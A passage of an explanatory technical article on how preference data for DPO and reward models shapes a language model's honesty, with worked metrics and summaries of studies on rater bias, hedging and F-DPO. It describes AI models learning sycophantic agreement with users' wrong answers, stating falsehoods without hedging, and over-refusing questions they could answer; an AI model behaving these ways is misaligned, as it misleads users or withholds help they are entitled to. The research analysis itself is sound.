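# How the construction of preference data shapes a language model's honesty

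## Honesty, preference pairs and the measures of success

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. To turn the model into an assistant, developers train it further, and much of this training uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The better answer is called the chosen answer and the other the rejected answer. Training on thousands of pairs makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones.

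Preference pairs can express almost any aim, from politeness to brevity, but honesty is an awkward one. Language models often give fluent false answers to questions outside what they have learned, and anyone who wants fewer of these has to decide which response to prefer over the false one. It could be a refusal, which here means declining for lack of knowledge ("I don't know") and not for safety; a hedge, which marks an answer as uncertain with wording such as "probably" or "I think"; or a vaguer answer that is correct. These choices can produce quite different models, including some that decline questions they would have answered correctly.

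### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Suppose someone asks a model what year a bridge in a small town opened. The model never learned the date, and if asked a hundred times, it gives about thirty different years. This time it answers "1907" without expressing any doubt, and happens to be right.

The answer is truthful because the statement is correct, but it is not honest, because the model gave 1907 only slightly more probability than a couple of dozen other years and its unhedged wording hid that uncertainty. "I'm guessing, but perhaps 1907" would have been honest even if the bridge had opened in 1931.

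*Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, defines an honest system as one that does not produce output that its own probabilities indicate is false or misleading, and does not omit things or distort its confidence to win approval. Because this definition compares an answer with what the model knows, an auditor can test for honesty without knowing the facts. The auditor rewords a question in adversarial ways and checks whether the stated confidence follows the model's probabilities or the questioner's approval.

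Calibration is the agreement between a model's expressed confidence and how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand answers with 70% confidence, about 700 of them will be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single correct guess. A model that gives dates for a hundred obscure bridges without expressing any doubt, and gets four right, is very poorly calibrated.

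*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) treats calibration as a finer-grained version of honesty. In its coarse version, a model is honest if it answers what it knows and admits what it does not. To apply even this version, a data builder has to find out what the model knows, usually by sampling several answers to each question and marking them against a reference answer. A question counts as known if the share of correct answers reaches a cut-off, called the knowledge threshold, and as unknown otherwise.

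This procedure makes the labels depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a model absorbed a false date during training and repeats it in every sample. The model is honest when it states that date, under the definition in *Position*, but the procedure labels the question unknown because the answers are wrong, so the model is expected to decline. Data built on such labels therefore trains partly for truthfulness, even if it is called honesty data.

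Some evaluations ignore what the model knows. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) measures "honesty" on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. An automatic judge labels each answer as truthful or not and as informative or not, and the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The lucky guess about the bridge would get full marks. Because the score is a product, a model that gives true but empty replies half the time and detailed falsehoods the other half scores 25 out of 100, although none of its answers is both true and informative.

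### How a pair changes a model

The simplest way to train an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce target answers and sees no rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues for going beyond imitation because a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold but should not assert it in half of its answers. A model trained to imitate human text risks repeating the misconception about as often as people do, whereas preference data lets the developer choose which answers the model should favor.

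Turning preferences into training requires some model of how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). The probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

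The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The judge has a 50% chance of preferring the chosen answer when the two rewards are equal, and about an 88% chance when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2.

A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. Its training makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

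Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drifting, and used the known form of its best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before preference training, usually the SFT model; $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model; $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts; and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

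$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, and let $\rho$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability: its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\rho_w$ for the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimises:

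$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. Each step raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both factors are 1 and every pair has the same weight.

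Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. A preference pair therefore records only the difference between two answers, not whether both were poor or both were acceptable.

A made-up case shows how loose that constraint is. Before training, a model responds to the bridge question with "I don't know" 1% of the time and with the wrong year 1912 20% of the time. The pair has the refusal as chosen and "1912" as rejected, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss for this pair starts at 0.693. Now consider these possible results of training:

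| Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of "1912" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.626 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.626 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.626 |

The loss is the same in every row because the ratio between the two answers has changed by the same factor of four. In the last row, the chosen answer has become less likely. The loss also doesn't measure where the missing probability went. It could have gone to the correct year or to another false one, depending on the model, the training procedure and the other pairs in the set.

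The two answers in a preference pair can also differ in unintended ways, and the model can learn those differences too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher share of correct claims. More factual answers also tended to be shorter, and DPO on such pairs can teach the model to write much less. They therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. DPO was a baseline in that work. Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers as the standard method for training models that reason at length before answering.

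### Five outcomes and the pairs between them

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked five kinds of reply to a factual question from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. It added that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

That text is the version of October 27, 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, the second of which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but do not mention the five-step ranking. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the whole document around five values on October 29, 2026. One of these is honesty and transparency, which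 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. These sources do not establish whether the five-step ranking remains word for word, so it is safest to cite it as OpenAI's position of October 2025.

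The ranking orders outcomes, but a model has to answer flatly, hedge or decline before anyone knows whether its answer is right. A flat answer ranks first if right and last if wrong, a hedged answer ranks second if right and fourth if wrong, and declining always ranks third. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the model is to be right. The exact confidence below which declining is better depends on how far apart the ranks are in value, which the ranking does not specify.

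OpenAI illustrated the dependence with MD5 hashes. MD5 turns any text into a random-looking string of 32 characters, which a language model cannot reliably work out without a tool. However, the hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it. For "hello", the Spec approves the correct string on its own and treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For "gremlin", whose hash the model has not memorised, it approves "I'm not sure" with a pointer to a suitable tool, and rejects a made-up hash even if the model adds "I believe". The best replies differ only because the model knows one hash and not the other.

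Other examples in the document depart slightly from the order. On a hard competition mathematics problem, a model commits a minor fault if it tries two approaches and reports failure, or if it offers a flawed solution but names the assumption it doubts. Saying "This question is too hard for me" counts as a violation, as does giving a confident wrong solution. "No answer" therefore ranks in the middle only when the model has made an attempt, at least where effort could help.

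Every way of building honesty data picks two of the five outcomes and sets one over the other. With the bridge that opened in 1907, the main constructions look like this:

| Chosen | Rejected | Outcomes compared | Fits when the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | "1912." | no answer over confident and wrong | does not know the date |
| "1907." | "I don't know." | confident and right over no answer | knows the date |
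| "I think it was 1912." | "1912." | hedged and wrong over confident and wrong | is unsure of the date |
| "1907." | "I think it was 1907." | confident and right over hedged and right | knows the date well |
| "In the early 1900s." | "1912." | right but less specific over confident and wrong | knows the date only roughly |

The last row does not fit the scheme neatly, because a partial answer is correct at a lower level of detail. OpenAI also endorsed less detailed answers for uncertain quantities. For example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age may say "over 100" or "100-150" but not "127".

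"I don't know" is the chosen answer in one row and the rejected answer in another, and the builder can't tell which row to use from the ranking alone. Suppose a model gives the right year in nine samples out of ten, and the builder happens to draw the tenth, "1912". Preferring "I don't know" to "1912" follows the ranking, which places declining to answer above a confident wrong answer. But the pair teaches the model to decline a question it would nearly always get right. For the same reason, pairs that suit one model can be wrong for another. A larger model may reliably give a date that a smaller one can't, and reusing the smaller model's dataset would then reward the larger one for declining questions it can answer.

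### Measures, with a worked example

Suppose a model is asked twelve questions, six known to it and six unknown. For simplicity, assume that whenever it tries to answer, it gets known questions right and unknown ones wrong. It answers eight questions, five correctly and three wrongly, and declines the other four, three unknown and one known.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It is 5/12, or 42%, over all twelve questions and 5/8, or 62.5%, over the eight the model attempted. Published results use both measures, and a model that declines more questions can raise its accuracy on attempted questions while lowering its accuracy over all questions.

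Refusal precision is the share of the model's refusals that are responses to unknown questions, here 3/4 or 75%. Refusal recall is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses to answer, 3/6 or 50%. The over-refusal rate is the share of known questions that it refuses, 1/6 or 17%.

*Alignment for Honesty* uses similar measures and compares the model before and after training. Its prudence score resembles refusal recall. Its over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model could answer before training that it declines afterward. The honesty score is the average of the prudence score and one minus the over-conservativeness score. This model's honesty score is 67%.

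The remaining measures need a number for confidence. That is already a complication, because OpenAI told its models to express doubt in ordinary words and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. An evaluator can ask for a percentage, take a probability from inside the model, or count how often answers that begin with "I think" turn out right. Say that the eight answers came with these stated confidences:

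| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where $b$ runs over the groups, $n_b$ is the number of answers in a group, $N$ the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ the group's accuracy and average confidence. The gaps here are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.125. Zero would be perfect.

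The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average of $(p_i - o_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total over the eight answers is 1.88, which gives a score of 0.235.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, five right and three wrong answers form 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in six pairs and ties in seven, the AUROC is 9.5/15, or 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence carries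 no information about which answers are right.

### Over-refusal, reflexive hedging and calibration

Training this model for honesty may have three different results, and all of them can look like progress to a reader who checks only one measure.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted | Over-refusal rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 62.5% | 17% | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.63 |
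| Over-refusal | 17% | 100% | 67% | 0.100 | 0.010 | undefined |
| Reflexive hedging | 42% | 62.5% | 17% | 0.025 | 0.235 | 0.50 |
| Calibration | 42% | 62.5% | 17% | 0.000 | 0.219 | 0.63 |

In the over-refusal row, the model has learned to decline all six unknown questions and four of the known ones. It answers only two questions, both correctly and at 90% confidence. Its accuracy on attempted questions is now perfect, and AUROC is undefined because there are no longer any errors to compare with the correct answers. But a user now gets two correct answers instead of five. The honesty score from *Alignment for Honesty* stays at 67% because the gain in prudence exactly offsets the loss on known questions.

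Reflexive hedging means hedging because training rewarded it, whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong. In the table, the model still answers the same eight questions with the same results, but now prefaces each answer with "I think" and a confidence of 60%. The refusal measures do not change, and ECE improves because 60% happens to be close to the overall accuracy. However, AUROC falls to 0.5, which means the hedges no longer serve their purpose of helping a user tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

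In the calibration row, the model now gives 75% where it used to give 90%, and 50% where it used to give 60%, so its confidence matches its accuracy. AUROC has not changed because the answers are still in the same order of confidence, with one wrong answer among the top four. To raise AUROC, the model would have to give its lowest confidence to the wrong answers. That requires better discrimination, which a uniform change of tone can't provide.

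## How human raters, reward models and AI judges rank answers that admit doubt

Most preference data records which of two answers a person or model liked better. These comparisons weren't designed to train honesty, but they still affect how a model expresses doubt. If judges usually pick "It opened in 1912" over "I think it opened in 1912", training on their choices makes the model more likely to leave out "I think", whether or not the date is right.

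Some dislike of hedging is reasonable, since OpenAI's October 2025 ranking also placed a hedged right answer below one stated plainly. But it placed a hedged wrong answer above one stated plainly, so a judge who marks down every hedge will rank wrong answers in reverse order.

### Raters and an early reward model

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why the language models of 2023 were overconfident. They sorted phrases into weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain". An answer with neither is a plain statement. GPT-3 and Llama 2 models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more weakeners than strengtheners. Models with that training used more strengtheners than weakeners.

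To find out why, they used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores could only reflect the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt -1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5.89 means that a plain opening would beat a doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

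The human choices used to train such a model show the same preference, but much more weakly. In the four training datasets, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters seem to penalise doubt without favouring extra certainty. This is weak evidence about the raters' motives, because texts that hedge may also be worse in other ways, and one of the datasets is synthetic.

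A small user experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why extra certainty doesn't raise an answer's ranking. They showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was plain. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Readers already take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges.

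### AI judges with the answer in front of them

Developers now often use language models in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges, using 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases expressing confidence or doubt to the answers without changing what they claimed. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and had only to decide whether the candidate was correct, so these phrases should have made no difference.

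Hedges made some judges much less accurate. When correct answers written by GPT-4 carried a hedge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in judging them fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo gained 2. When judges had to pick the right answer from a pair without a reference answer, all five did worse if only the right answer was hedged. Llama-3-70B's accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 72.0%, and GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%.

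With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the experimenters added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time. Some of that drop was justified, because the added hedges were reflexive and the plain answer deserved to win when both were right. But the figure also includes judging errors, such as a hedged right answer losing to a flat wrong one. A model that started hedging could therefore score much worse on a leaderboard run by such a judge, even if it knew exactly as much as before.

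Human judges did far better than the AI judges at the marking task. Nine people marked samples of 100 answers against reference answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. People choosing the better of two texts may use tone as a clue to which writer knows more, but they can ignore tone when they have an answer key. Giving human raters a reference answer is therefore a plausible way to reduce the effect of tone, although it was not enough for the AI judges, which also had the reference answers.

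### Reward models in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked whether newer reward models had outgrown the problem. They tested four strong recent ones, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, plus the same OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. Their standard was the order in OpenAI's ranking without the "no answer" step. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. A sound reward $r$ should then satisfy

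$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

Every hedged answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Across four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The OpenAssistant model, which is older, scored at chance on school mathematics even without hedges and had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop doesn't show that it was robust.

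The reward models did worst on the last step of the order, which is scoring a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the Llama-based Skywork model did this only 2.4% of the time. The hedged wrong answer scored higher more than half the time in just one of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to give wrong answers without hedging.

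Fein and colleagues also built a repair that needs no retraining. It works on the list of numbers that the reward model computes from a text just before turning it into a score:

1. Write each answer twice, once with the hedge and once without, and record the numbers for both versions.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds roughly to "this text hedges".
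3. When scoring a new answer, remove the part of its numbers that lies along that direction, then compute the score as usual.

After this, hedging the correct answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

A repair that only removed the penalty for hedging would encourage models to hedge by reflex. For good calibration, the repaired scores should favour hedges on questions where doubt is warranted. To test this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and counted how often the plain correct answer outscored the hedged version. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

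| Repaired reward model | MMLU, ranked correctly | MMLU, ranked wrongly | GSM8K, ranked correctly | GSM8K, ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 63% | 42% | 67% | 45% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 70% | 50% | 74% | 61% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 65% | 34% | 60% | 51% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| OpenAssistant | 58% | 39% | 62% | 40% |

Before the repair, the three Skywork models scored the plain version higher more than 95% of the time in every column. After it, all five models favour the plain version more often on questions they rank correctly than on those they rank incorrectly, so their scores follow uncertainty to some extent. On mathematics, however, two of the models still favour the plain version when they are wrong. The hedged version also wins between a quarter and two fifths of the time on questions the models rank correctly, so the scores can reward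 needless hedging.

The uncertainty in the table is the reward model's, not that of the assistant being trained, so the repaired score could reward the assistant for hedging on a date it reliably knows, and no adjustment of this kind can solve that problem.

A related test attached the labels "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how closely the reward model's preferred label correlated with whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the two Llama-based models, which had started out better. Removing them at half strength avoided this drop. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not study how much of the bias an assistant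 picks up when trained on the reward model's scores.

### Users who prefer a false answer to none

The comparisons so far have been between answers with and without a hedge. Many honesty datasets instead pair a refusal with a wrong answer, and ordinary preferences favor the wrong answer even more strongly than they favor the unhedged one.

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed online workers in the United States pairs of ChatGPT replies about events too recent for the model to know. In one reply, the model admitted that it might not know the answer, and the other reply gave false information. Although the instructions stated this, participants chose the false reply in 69.6% of 355 comparisons.

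In a second version, participants had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The experimenters hoped this would make people take responsibility for their choice, but the result barely changed. Participants still chose the false reply in 68.25% of 400 choices. Most of those who chose it knew it was false, since they answered the follow-up question correctly 85% of the time.

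The size of the effect deserves some caution. Participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes and had no use for the information. In the second version, the preference for falsehoods came almost entirely from people with a bachelor's degree, who chose them 76% of the time. Participants with a graduate-school education chose them 16% of the time and those with a high-school education 10%, but these two groups made only 54 choices in total. When asked directly, participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust. Preference data records what people click on, which can differ from what they say they value.

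Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closer to normal use by not telling participants which replies were false. They had 599 people rate a series of 18 replies written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were correct, some contained deliberate falsehoods, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so failing to notice errors does not fully explain why refusals satisfied them least.

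In the same study, explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the system had found conflicting information, made it more satisfying when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People also did not rate the other answers of an assistant that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused. Nahar and colleagues collected ratings of single replies and trained no model on them. But a developer who turned such satisfaction ratings into preference pairs would often label the false answer as chosen and "I'm unable to answer" as rejected, the reverse of what an honesty dataset needs.

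### Training for agreement

Raters and reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy. Fein and colleagues measured it on questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction that worked for hedges failed here because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

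Rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims might also distort its internal probabilities, which any honest expression of doubt has to rely on. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. A second reward added up to 0.5 points for words that express certainty. Training used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

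Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used the probability it gave its preferred option as its confidence. Expected calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the untouched model and 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on ordinary trivia. Accuracy hardly changed, and the difference in calibration error from the untouched model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so Sahoo did not find the collapse in calibration that the paper's title describes.

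The experiment doesn't show that agreement training is harmless. The training was short, and it may have had little effect because the model already tended to correct the planted error, doing so on two of the three prompts checked beforehand. Even a larger effect would have been hard to interpret, since the training rewarded agreement, hedging and certain-sounding words all at once. The experiment also measured probabilities inside the model, which can stay intact while the model's wording becomes more confident. The findings on raters and reward models would suggest that kind of change in wording.

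### Asking judges to rate honesty

An obvious response is to tell judges that honesty counts. Two widely used open datasets do this by making honesty one of four aspects that the judge rates. UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 pairs rated by GPT-4, and the preference mixture for the open model Tülu 3 contains about 270,000 rated by GPT-4o. For Tülu 3, the other three aspects are helpfulness, instruction following and truthfulness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of how preference data shapes writing style, describes both datasets.

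UltraFeedback defines honesty as knowing what one does and doesn't know and expressing uncertainty about the problem at hand. That is close to the definitions in the previous section, but a judge that reads only the finished text cannot fully apply it. The judge can see that "I think it was 1907" expresses doubt, and it may know the right answer itself. But it can't tell whether the doubt matches the writer's knowledge, because the text doesn't show whether the model would give the same year in every sample or in one out of thirty.

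Lower ratings on other aspects can also outweigh a higher rating for honesty. If a dataset weighted honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following equally, a refusal that scored two points higher than a fluent but wrong answer on honesty, and two points lower on both helpfulness and instruction following, would still rank below it unless a higher truthfulness score made up the difference.

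UltraFeedback's builders included a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, in the instructions to the models that wrote its answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the honesty principle made models use more contrasts built on "rather than", a construction that raters and reward models also favour. This is some evidence that an instruction to be honest can change an answer's style in ways that have little to do with what the model knows.

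### Correcting the pairs with factual labels

Factuality-aware DPO, or F-DPO, keeps the original judges' preferences but reverses them when they favor a false answer over a true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the one-word answer "Canberra".

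The method labels every answer with $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or made-up claim. For each pair it computes $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$, the label of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one. In the Sydney pair this is 0 − 1 = −1, which means the hallucinated answer was chosen over the factual one, so the method swaps them. After these swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if a factual answer is chosen over a hallucinated one and 0 if both answers have the same label.

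Training then uses the DPO loss with one added term, a margin of size $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l} - \lambda\,\Delta h\right)\right)\right].$$

When $\Delta h$ is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When it is 1, the factual answer must beat the false one by a further $\lambda$ before the loss becomes small. The main results use a very large margin, $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a pair with the margin initially affects the model's updates about twice as strongly as one without. By the time $\log(\rho_w/\rho_l)$ reaches 20, an ordinary pair's effect has fallen to about an eighth of its maximum, while that of a pair with the margin has barely weakened, so the factual pairs keep influencing training.

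Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, using GPT-4o-mini to label the answers and a language model to write extra false versions of correct ones. Of these pairs, 20,000 rank a factual answer above a hallucinated one, 15,000 contain two factual answers, and 10,000 contain two hallucinated ones. They trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested the swap and the margin separately for five of them. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

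| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which fits the evidence that general preferences do not reliably favour the truth. Each correction helped on its own in all five models shown. Combining them worked best in four, while in Gemma-2-9B the swap alone did slightly better. The margin-only entries for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three reported measures, which may be a copying error. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all seven models, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before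 any preference training, at 11.6% against 9.8%.

The gains carry over only partly to other tests. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, most changes were tiny, but Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. Its factuality scores also seem to measure more than factual accuracy. In one published example, the request was for help breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave a reply that played along 1 out of 10 for factuality and a reply that declined 9, citing law and ethics.

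For honesty, the larger limitation is the labelling. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to label an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable. Under that rule, "I don't know" and "in the early 1900s" would probably get the same label as the wrong year, "1912". If either were paired with "1912", both answers would then count as hallucinations, and F-DPO would keep the original raters' ranking. The method can correct a rater who prefers Sydney to Canberra as Australia's capital, but it is likely to leave the bias against admitting doubt unchanged.

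## Refusals against wrong answers

Raters tend to choose a false answer over an admission of ignorance, so developers who want the model to admit ignorance instead need another rule for labeling each pair. One option is to mark the model's answer as preferred when it usually gets the question right, and a refusal as preferred when it usually gets the question wrong.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the early reference experiment for this construction in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. Their main model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open assistant that Meta released in 2023. The model's scores are now outdated, but the experiment is still worth examining because it varied the labels as well as the training method.

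### Labelling questions by repeated sampling

Cheng and colleagues used about 79,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with reference answers, for training and another 11,313 for testing. To label each question known or unknown, they sampled ten answers from the model, with enough randomness that the answers would vary if the model was unsure. They counted an answer as right if it contained a reference answer, a check that agrees with human markers about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.

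The main experiments used a knowledge threshold of 1.0, so a question counted as unknown if any sampled answer was wrong. Llama-2-7b-chat met this standard on 45.05% of the test questions.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability $p^{10}$. The chance that a question gets the label "known" is then as follows:

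| How often the model is right | Labelled known at threshold 1.0 | Labelled known at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 15% |

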